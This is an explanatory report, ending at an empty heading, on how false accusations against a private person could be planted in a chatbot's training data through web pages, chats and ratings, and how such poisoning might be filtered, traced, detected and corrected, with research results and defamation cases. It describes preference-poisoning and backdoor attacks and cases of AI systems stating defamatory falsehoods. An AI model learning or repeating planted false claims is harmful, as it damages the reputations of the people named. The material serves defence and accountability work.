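A second model can read every chat at low cost, but it may have no more information about Varnham than the first, and it may also reject true corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise disputed answers from real conversations with and without seeing the users' complaints. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

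The researchers then picked out cases in which only the revision made with the user's help had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in only 34% of cases when the large model wrote the revisions and 54% when the small model did. These figures are uncertain because an AI judge decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on the real conversations. In a cleaner test, with errors the researchers had inserted, the strong model chose correctly in 55% and 81% of cases, respectively.

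This makes it risky to discard feedback just because a model disagrees with it. Users are most helpful when they know something the model doesn't, and a false correction about Varnham looks much the same as a true one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to keep only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. That filter would remove one person's request for a vegan recipe, but a claim that Varnham has a conviction would probably get through because it is presented as a fact, not a preference. Similarly, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues report in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) that self-distillation from users' replies mostly ignores irrelevant replies but doesn't by itself distinguish honest signals from hostile ones.

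A second model might do better if it flagged any chat that accuses a named private person of a crime, which is a simpler task than deciding whether the accusation is true. That rule would also remove chats from crime victims and people asking for legal advice, but developers may be able to do without them. Kleine Buening and colleagues got better results from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat, than from a random sample of the same size.

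### Defences that researchers have tested

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that replaces answers a classifier flags as toxic with kinder ones, then uses preference tuning to make the model favour the replacements. The defence reduced toxicity even when the classifier's ability to find one type of toxic chat had fallen by up to 85%. A developer could try the same with accusations, replacing them with a statement that the model has no reliable information about the person. But the experiments covered only toxic language, and the method may be less effective against accusations because learning that one is false doesn't help a model judge another, while examples of one insult may help it avoid others.

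Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence for the case where an attacker reverses some of the judgements in a set of preference pairs. They worked mainly with a simplified kind of model, in which the effect of reversing a pair depends only on how much its two answers differ:

impact = β × distance between the two answers

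The distance is between numerical descriptions of the answers, and β is the same setting as in DPO. The developer estimates *K*, the largest number of judgements that an attacker could have reversed, and deletes the *K* pairs with the highest impact. Another version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version requires the developer to identify the attacker, and the researchers proved limits on how far the remaining reversed pairs could move the model.

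In experiments on public preference data, deletion helped most when the attacker had reversed high-impact pairs. If nobody attacks, the developer still loses *K* honest pairs. Deletion is also poorly suited to Varnham's case. An answer that calls her a piano tuner and one that calls her a piano tuner with a criminal conviction may differ by only a few words, so the pair could have a low impact score and stay in the training data.

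### Fact-checking

Fact-checking is the only one of these filters that uses evidence from outside the chat. A checker could search court records and news reports for the conviction. Finding no record would be a good reason not to train on the claim, though it wouldn't prove the claim false, because many records aren't online. But an automated checker that searches the open web might find the accuser's own page and treat it as confirmation.

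Checking accusations by hand is slow. If 1,000 chats in a set of a million each accused a named private person of something, and each took half an hour to check, the work would take 500 hours. It would also show the accusations to more people. Discarding unverified accusations is faster and protects the people named just as well, though it would discard true accusations too.

### Whether honest feedback drowns out an attack

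Some evidence supports the common argument that these attacks matter little because millions of honest users will outweigh one liar. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need to add a great many preference pairs. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, an attacker limited to prompts and ratings had to poison half the training examples to get invented facts into open-ended answers, although an attacker who could write the examples directly needed to poison only 10%.

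Other experiments needed much smaller shares of the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one in which 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, and another in which models were manipulated by reversing 0.3% of the judgements. Even those shares can amount to many ratings, since 0.3% of a million is 3,000. The results don't show how easily a model could learn a claim about a person from ratings.

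Honest ratings of recipes and computer code contain nothing that contradicts the story about Varnham, so her enemy's 200 ratings could be a tiny share of the total and still be the only ones that mention her.

Volume protects her better by making it less likely that the developer uses her enemy's chats at all. If a developer picks 100,000 chats at random from a billion, it will pick an average of 0.02 of his 200, so most likely none. That protection shrinks if the developer trains on a larger share of its chats or doesn't choose at random. WildFeedback looked for conversations in which users complained or corrected the chatbot, since those are the most useful for training. An enemy who keeps insisting that the chatbot has left out Varnham's conviction would produce chats of this kind. If a developer first narrowed its billion chats to the 3% with such feedback, and all 200 of his were among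 them, the average would rise to about 0.7.

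## Finding out what entered training

A head teacher who wants the school's pianos tuned asks a chatbot about Odile Varnham, and the answer includes the false claim that she was convicted of theft. Varnham can learn much about where the answer came from by questioning the chatbot herself. To show that a particular page or chat caused the answer, someone would need the training data and probably a second round of training.

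### Questioning the chatbot

Varnham can start by asking the same question from a fresh account, with search and memory off. If the accusation disappears, search or memory probably supplied it, but a few clean answers don't clear the weights. If the model makes the accusation in a fraction *q* of its answers, the chance of getting *n* answers in a row without it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 10%, she would get 20 clean answers in a row about 12% of the time. She would need 29 clean answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if *q* is 1%.

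Even if the accusation appears repeatedly, the model may be making it up. One check is to ask the same questions about invented piano tuners with equally rare names. If the theft accusation also appears in answers about many of them, the model is probably guessing. If it appears in 15 of 20 answers about Varnham and in none about the invented tuners, the model has probably learned something connected with her name.

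A model's accusation could come from a news report about a different person. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced 1,592 wrong answers from a model with 8 billion weights to the training passages that had most influenced them. They found an influential passage that supported the model's answer in only 28.5% of cases, and many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the answer key had "comedian". More often the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Similarly, a model could accuse Varnham because its training data includes a report about another Varnham who stole something. Some of the invented tuners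 should therefore share her first name or surname.

The wording of the questions also matters. "Was Odile Varnham convicted of theft?" puts the accusation into the prompt, and the model may go along with it. Open requests, such as a short biography or advice on whether to hire her, are a fairer test. Asking only one direct question can also miss a planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities, then had them answer yes-or-no questions in a guessing game. In their smallest model, false training changed the outcome of 63 rounds from the true capital to the false one. In 26 of those rounds, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly.

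Varnham should look for any claim of a crime, since a model can repeat the accusation of theft without mentioning the hospice. Even a matching detail isn't reliable evidence that a model was trained on the false claim. In the bushfire experiment, models that weren't trained on the false posts often produced one of the same wrong figures, 133. A detail helps only if a model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance, such as an odd misspelling or the name of a hospice that doesn't exist.

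Comparing model versions gives a rough date for when an accusation entered training. If a model whose training data ends in March produces the accusation and the first page carrying it went up in July, that page can't be the source. The page's author may even have copied the story from a chatbot. If the accusation appears only in the output of models with later data, planting is more plausible but still not certain, because newer models also differ in size, tuning and how readily they produce answers about private people. A developer's stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, while chats and ratings are added later.

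Finally, Varnham can search the web for the accusation. If she finds it, a developer could have collected it, and an archived copy may show when it was online. If she finds nothing, a site owner may have deleted it, or it may have come from a private chat.

Her case would be strongest this way if the accusation recurred with search off, didn't appear in answers about the invented tuners, appeared only in models trained after a certain page went up, and shared an unlikely detail with that page. That would be good evidence that the models learned the claim from that page or a copy of it. It wouldn't show that anyone meant a model to learn it, since people also spread rumours for human readers.

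### Searching the training text

Anyone who holds the training data can search it for her name. Reading trillions of words for every query would take too long, so search tools index the text in advance. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "Odile Varnham" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

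Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool on top of infini-gram that starts from a chatbot's answer and searches the model's training data. It covers the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its training data. For one of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those made up of the least common words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the main search took about 4.5 seconds.

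The documents the tool finds are often only loosely related to the answer. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. In an earlier round, GPT-4o's scores mostly agreed with a human expert's. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. If the chatbot's reply about Varnham contains "convicted of stealing from a children's hospice", the tool might return a report about someone else.

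Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper, tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source first. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that many documents shared. Rewriting web pages before training would cause the same problem. Graf and colleagues found that a planted claim often survives such rewriting in different words.

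Varnham's name is rare and would usually remain after a rewrite, so it makes a better search term than any sentence about her. A search that doesn't find it would nearly rule out a planted web page, unless the page misspelled her name or referred to her only as "the town's piano tuner". If the search finds 300 pages accusing her, they are the most likely source of the claim, but if it finds three accurate pages and no accusation, the model probably made the story up.

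A developer could avoid much of this investigation by keeping a log of where each training example came from. For a web page, the log would record the address, the date of the crawl, any rewriting, and the training runs that used it. For a chat, it would record how the developer turned the conversation into an example and whether a rating was involved. The developer could then trace a rewritten passage back to the original page, which text search can't always find. But if a developer separates chats from user accounts before training, as OpenAI says it does, the log may identify the chat but not the user.

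### Matching a claim and influencing an answer

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if its developer removed one training example and trained it again. The usual formula is

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(page)

Here *g* is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how training on a text would change each weight. If the page and the answer would change the weights in similar directions, the page gets a high score. The term *H* describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and dividing by it corrects for some weights mattering more than others. In a large model, *H* would be a table with billions of rows and columns, so every practical method approximates it.

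Chang and colleagues built one such method, TrackStar, and used it to search all 365 million passages on which they had trained their 8-billion-weight model. TrackStar shrinks each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the index still takes up 87 terabytes. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and with Gecko, which compares passages by meaning. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on each of the ten highest-ranked passages and recorded the average rise in the probability of the correct answer.

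| Method | Facts for which the top ten included a passage stating the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search was much better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer. These were often different passages. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability less than TrackStar's choices did. The right-hand column is only an estimate of influence, because it measures the effect of an extra training step rather than the effect of removing a page from the original training.

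Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested methods for tracing what a model knows back to sentences in its training text. They trained small models on a body of text, then again without the sentences that connected the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then traced the facts that a model knew only when trained with those sentences. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences returned by the most consistent method mentioned both halves, and 66% mentioned just one.

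In Varnham's case, a tracing tool might therefore give high scores to her chess results or to reports of thefts by other people. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unwarranted blame, which here could fall on the owner of a harmless website. Their largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew, influential passages were more likely to state the fact, so tracing may work better on large models than these figures suggest.

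The most direct proof of cause is to train the model again without the suspected pages and see whether the accusation disappears:

effect = P(accusation with the pages) − P(accusation without them)

Even retraining a model without the suspect text may not show whether that text was the source of a claim. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences from Wikipedia, the share of facts their model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Models can sometimes reach the same answer from other text, and removing some sentences improved answers about other facts. Results can also differ between training runs on the same data, as they did in the bushfire experiment, so one retrained model may not be enough.

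Repeating all of pretraining to investigate one accusation would be far too expensive, but repeating a late stage can be feasible. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the last stage of pretraining for a small OLMo model with some of the text replaced. That stage used 50 billion tokens, while the earlier training used 4 trillion. They could do this because the Allen Institute had published the saved model, the data and the order in which the data was used. A commercial developer that kept the same records could test a suspected claim this way if the claim had entered training in a late stage.

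### Testing for a page from the outside

An investigator who doesn't have the training data can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. Training on a page usually makes the model assign slightly higher probability to its words. But some pages are easy to predict anyway, so the stronger methods compare the model with reference models that haven't seen the page.

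Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the chance that a text from the training set scores higher than a text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well one of the best methods could do. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for their largest model, which had about a billion weights. It reached 0.744 for a small model trained twice on the same data.

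Banaei and colleagues ran the test under even better conditions. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair went into the training data. As a reference, they used the model from the Allen Institute's own run, which was identical apart from the replaced text. With this near-perfect comparison, the AUC was 0.767 for documents the model had read once. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of unseen documents, the test caught just 3.8% of the documents that had been in training. An adjusted score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised that to 31.4%. Methods without a reference model performed close to chance.

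A test like this can easily mislead someone who checks many pages. Suppose 1% of the pages under suspicion really were in the training set. At the basic setting, the share of flagged pages that really were there is

(0.01 × 0.038) / (0.01 × 0.038 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 3.7%

More than 96% of the flagged pages would be false alarms. If half the suspected pages had been in the training set, about 79% of the flags would be right.

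Repetition makes detection much easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted the same paper several times, the test began to catch most papers somewhere between four and eight copies. Combining evidence from different documents also helped, with 13 matched pairs enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time. A campaign of several hundred pages against Varnham would therefore leave a stronger signal than one blog post. The signal also persisted, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the model's full later tuning.

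But Varnham would need pages for comparison that are of the same kind as her accuser's and known not to have been in training. Training on similar topics alone can make a page look as if it had been included. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers that the model had never read became more predictable because it had read others like them, and this effect was larger than the additional effect of including a particular paper. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a convincing test needs a known rate of false alarms, and that measuring this rate requires a version of the model that hadn't trained on the page. No outsider has such a version of a commercial model.

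*CheckMIABench* (2026) found that current methods of testing whether a model was trained on a particular page had limited success on a cleaned set of training data. Some earlier studies reported better results because they compared old pages from the training data with pages written after training ended. A program can tell those apart from their dates and topics without looking at the model. Most methods also need the probability that the model gives to each word, which many chatbots don't show. Even a successful test would establish only that a page was in the training data, not that it caused the accusation.

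### Marks planted in advance

A website owner can get much firmer evidence by preparing for it. The owner generates 1,000 random strings of characters, chooses one at random, publishes it on the site and keeps the other 999 private. If a model later finds the published string easier to predict than all the private ones, the owner has good evidence that the developer trained on the site. In general, the chance of a result at least this good by luck is

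(1 + b) / (1 + m)

where *m* is the number of private strings and *b* is how many of them score at least as well as the published one. Here that gives one in 1,000. Because the owner chose the string at random, this test has the known false-alarm rate that ordinary membership inference lacks.

The mark has to appear often enough for a model to learn it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, used random-looking codes already in web text as marks. They could reliably detect a code in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, if it had occurred at least 90 times in the training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, put invented sentences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They detected long sequences repeated many times with an AUC of 0.75. Filters that remove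 duplicates can delete such marks, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a developer who knows about the marks could also target them for removal.

Another approach uses invented facts instead of random characters. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes marks written in ordinary prose. An owner can check for them by asking the finished chatbot a question, without needing word probabilities, and they are more likely than random characters to get through filters. Such a mark is in effect a harmless planted claim, so its survival through later tuning is some evidence that a harmful claim could survive too.

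*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) presents a way to detect watermarked training data with a guaranteed limit on false alarms and no access to the model's internals. The experiments covered fine-tuning data, so they are weaker evidence that the method works for web pages collected for pretraining.

None of this helps Varnham with an accusation that is already online, because her enemy has no reason to mark his pages. A local newspaper could mark its site, including the comment section, and later find out whether a developer had trained on it. A positive result would show that comments on the site can reach a model, but not that the comment about Varnham did.

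### Scanning a model for poison

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) published a collection of about 800 deliberately poisoned models for testing methods that developers or auditors could use to check whether a model contains any planted behaviour. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

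The most successful method ranked about 24,000 random pieces of words, plus the real trigger, by how often they produced the bad behaviour when each was added to around 150 test prompts. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. A real auditor would have a harder job, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Some of the first places also meant little. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the bad behaviour too.

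Methods that build a suspicious prompt step by step never found the planted trigger, though they found other ways of making the models misbehave. A method that also measures how each candidate affects the relevant weights recovered the trigger 42% of the time, according to *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues about the same project. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to leak poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes.

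A claim about Varnham has no separate trigger to find. ToxScreen includes a similar case, a group of models trained to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him, without any code word. In the strongest version at each model size, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in the collection, because an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target won't see it. But the models learned a hostile tone rather than a false fact, and most of the poisoned models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, far more than an outsider could achieve in pretraining.

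Varnham suspects that she is the target, so she can run the scan by asking the model about herself. A developer can't easily do that for everyone. Asking 20 questions about each of 100 million people would produce 2 billion answers, and another program would then have to decide which accusations were false. It would take less work to search the training data for rare names that suddenly appear next to accusations of crime, then question the model about those names.

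General tests are unlikely to reveal poisoning. Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 points. But noticing the change requires a clean model for comparison, and models trained to be hostile to one person scored higher than clean ones, which would be unlikely to cause concern. When Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals, it scored only 0.31 points lower on a broad knowledge test than a model trained on the true ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

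### What outsiders can see

Some open models, such as OLMo, have public training data, so Varnham or someone helping her could search all of it for her name in an afternoon. But "open" often means only that the weights are public. Anyone can download such a model and measure its word probabilities, but they can't search its training data.

With a closed commercial model, an outsider can check whether Common Crawl has a copy of the accuser's page. A copy would show that the page was available to many developers, but not that this one kept it. The developer could run all the searches described above, and Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the training data. Chats have no public archive like Common Crawl. Developers have good reason to keep users' conversations private, so unless a court orders disclosure, outsiders can't find out whether the developer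 used a chat accusing Varnham.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main public datasets, the crawlers and their collection dates, and whether the provider trained on users' interactions with its models. For crawled text, providers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, and small companies give a shorter list.

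California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop their generative AI systems. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size, collection dates, any cleaning, and whether they contain personal information.

Neither law would reveal a planted claim. A newspaper's domain might appear on the EU list, but the list doesn't name individual pages or the comments under them. A new blog attacking Varnham might be too small to appear at all. A statement that the data includes personal information would be true of almost any large crawl, and Varnham would learn nothing about herself from it.

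The summaries are more useful for ruling out sources. If a developer states that it didn't train a model on users' chats, a chat is an unlikely source for that model's accusation. If its crawl ended in March, a page from July is also an unlikely source. Both conclusions depend on the developer's account being accurate, which Varnham cannot check.

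## Correcting a false claim and the rights of the person named

Suppose Odile Varnham shows that a chatbot keeps falsely saying that a court convicted her of theft, and she asks the developer to fix it. The developer could train a new model without the pages that accuse her, train the existing model on the correct facts, edit or erase the claim in the model, block answers about her, or make the chatbot search the web before it answers. None of these remedies fully solves the problem. Their limits also matter legally, because a court judging the developer's response may ask what the developer could have done.

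### Removing the source

The most thorough remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the pages that contain the accusation. In the bushfire study, models trained on neutral text instead of the false posts almost never produced claims of arson arrests. But the developer has to find every copy of the claim, including reworded ones, and even then a model can sometimes reach the same answer from other text, as Sindlinger and colleagues found. Pretraining also costs far too much to repeat for one person, so Varnham would probably have to wait for the next model.

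A cheaper option is to delete the pages and continue training the existing model on other text, hoping that the claim fades. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on models that had learned false capital cities, training them further on geography statements that left out the affected countries. The models began their answers with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 after it.

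The false statements had made up about 35% of the earlier training text, so a claim planted in less of the text might fade more easily. Training on clean text did gradually weaken the switch to German that Souly and colleagues had planted. Still, the result suggests that a claim won't necessarily disappear once its source is gone.

### Training on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu had more success when they trained the models on the true capitals, but their tests showed that some of the models couldn't use what they had relearned.

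The test was a game called Guess the Capital. Each board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one. The model can't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a rule picks the city that best fits its answers. The rule can correct for one wrong answer. It never changes, so a worse score has to come from worse answers. Choosing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

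In the main correction experiment, the researchers used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. They replaced every true statement about 11 capitals with a false one, rotating the capitals among the countries. Control models trained on the true statements instead. Both groups then received the same further training, about two million tokens on the true capitals.

After this correction, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. But in the game they scored 10.8%, slightly worse than chance, while the control models scored 88.4%. A developer who checked only the direct comparisons would have wrongly considered the problem solved.

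The corrected models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so those errors hadn't come back. But the models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it wasn't. The poisoned models had scored 81–94% in the game before the correction, so the collapse happened during the corrective training. The control models went through the same training without collapsing, which suggests that the collapse depended on the earlier poisoning.

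The test covered only three runs of one small model. Each run used a different set of 11 capitals, 55 direct comparisons and 275 boards. The researchers had started with nine combinations of models and types of fact, such as capitals and atomic numbers. They stopped six because the unpoisoned models couldn't play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, some unpoisoned models also did badly after correction, so the researchers could link the damage to poisoning only in the Qwen capitals experiment.

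Poisoning did much less lasting harm when the researchers added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. The corrected models preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time, and their game score fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. But the false statements may still have had some influence. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 of 165 for models that had never learned it.

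The weaker form is closer to what happens on the web, where nobody can replace all the honest text about a subject. Varnham's case also differs because there is no single correct answer to put in place of the false claim, as there is for a capital city. The developer would have to teach the model that she has no convictions, in enough wordings for it to use that fact. This would also add information about a private person to the model, although OpenAI, for one, trains its models to avoid sharing private information about individuals.

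The developer should also test the correction with more than direct questions. The eight models that had learned false capitals preferred the false answer in nearly every direct test, but in the game their answers led to the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards. A direct question can therefore overstate the effect of a planted claim as well as miss it.

### Editing or erasing one claim

Model editing changes a small part of a model to replace a single fact, without retraining on a large amount of text. An early method appeared in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues. They treated one layer of the model as a table that takes in a pattern for a name and returns information about it. The edit changes the layer's weights *W* so that

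W_new × k = v

Here *k* is the pattern for the name and *v* represents the new fact. Of the changes that satisfy this equation, the method uses the one that should disturb other names least. In a test on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one on about 96% of reworded prompts.

*MQuAKE* (2023), by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, tested whether edited models could combine a new fact with others. For example, a model that has learned a country has a new prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. A model with six billion weights answered 43% of the original questions correctly before editing, but only 8% of the questions that depended on the new facts after editing with the strongest method tested. Similarly, an edited model might state that Varnham has no convictions but still advise a school against hiring her.

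Unlearning aims to remove a claim without replacing it. Typically, the developer trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models treated this way retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers rounded each weight to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change.

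Those experiments didn't involve planted accusations. A claim that a model learned from a few hundred pages may be easier to remove than a whole book. But even if unlearning succeeded, the model would have almost no information about Varnham and might therefore invent a new accusation.

### Blocking a name

A filter on the chatbot's output can be put in place within hours because it doesn't change the model's weights. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it restored the name within days. Users found that several other names also stopped the chatbot, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had previously produced false accusations against both men.

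The filter could stop an accusation completely if the answer had to include the name, but a filter of this kind wouldn't catch a description such as "the town's piano tuner". OpenAI published no success rate. The filter also affected everyone called David Mayer and anyone who asked for a summary of a document containing the name. Someone who put the name into a document could make ChatGPT stop partway through another user's task.

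Such blocks are harder to target when two people's names have similar spellings. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes a lawsuit by Jeffery Battle, who teaches about aerospace. Microsoft's Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Blocking one spelling might miss the other, while blocking both would remove correct information about both people.

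Blocking Varnham's name would affect few other people because it is so rare, but she could lose work if people use a chatbot to find a piano tuner. A narrower filter could block only answers that link her name to a crime. It would still need to detect indirect accusations, such as advice to keep her away from the donations box.

### Relying on live search

A chatbot can also give a correct answer from text it has just looked up, even if its weights still contain the false claim. In a small test with one corrected model, Tian and Rizoiu put the true capital in the prompt, and the model chose correctly on all 55 boards, up from 43. With an irrelevant fact in the prompt instead, it chose correctly on 44. In the bushfire study, supplying the correct legal categories removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers tested, but three of the answers still gave a wrong number of charges.

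Search works less well when the chatbot misreads its sources or finds bad ones. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes one alleged example. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim.

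Search could make things worse for Varnham, because it might find her accuser's pages. She would need an accurate page that search engines rank highly. The model could also repeat the claim whenever a user switched search off or a company used the same model without it.

### What courts have decided

The main court cases so far concern false statements that AI systems allegedly made up or produced by mixing up people or sources. None has established that an outsider planted a claim in a model's training data.

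| Case | Statement the claimant calls false | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host had been accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft*, Maryland | An aerospace educator had a terrorist's criminal record | The court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024 |
| *LTL LED v. Google*, Minnesota | The state's attorney general had sued a solar company | A federal court returned the case to the state court in January 2026 |
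| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | An activist had a criminal record and faced accusations of sexual assault | The judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for three murders | The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026; Keene amended his complaint in October |
| Two publishers against Google, Munich | The companies had links to scams | The court issued a temporary injunction in 2026, which Google challenged |

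Under American defamation law, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault to some degree, and caused harm. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people like Varnham usually have to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

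*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the radio host Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI for three independent reasons. The court found that a reasonable reader in the user's position wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he couldn't recover damages. The user was a journalist who knew that ChatGPT made things up, and he had the real court complaint to check. ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the document. Within about 90 minutes, he worked out that the accusation was false.

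A head teacher looking for a piano tuner would have none of those advantages, so the first reason might not apply in Varnham's case. The second could be harder for her to overcome. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes passages from the judgment showing that Walters offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken. The court also refused to hold that releasing a chatbot that makes mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make developers liable however careful they were.

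The activist Robby Starbuck has had more success so far in his case against Google, partly because it is at an earlier stage. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google argued that he hadn't adequately described who received the statements, how Google acted with actual malice, or how the statements harmed him, but it didn't argue that they were true.

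Judge Adams rejected all three arguments in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Delaware's rules at this stage require only that success be possible, and she had to accept the facts Starbuck alleged. One was that Google's chatbot had said it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the judge left the question of its reliability for later. She also didn't decide whether an AI system's answer can be defamatory, because Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that it can.

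Adams distinguished the case from Walters's, which the Georgia court had decided after the parties gathered evidence. She declined to rely on Google's warnings to users because nothing in the record showed who had seen them. She noted that, under Delaware law, Starbuck doesn't have to prove anyone believed the statements. If other courts followed this approach, it would help Varnham in cases where readers doubted the accusation but decided not to risk hiring her.

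Keene's case also depends on what Google did after he complained. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges in his amended complaint that he contacted Google in May and June 2025 to complain, and that false statements appeared as late as September 2026. He also alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI system. As a limited public figure, he has to prove actual malice. The records available on 15 October showed no response from Google to the amended complaint.

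### Rulings and rights in Europe

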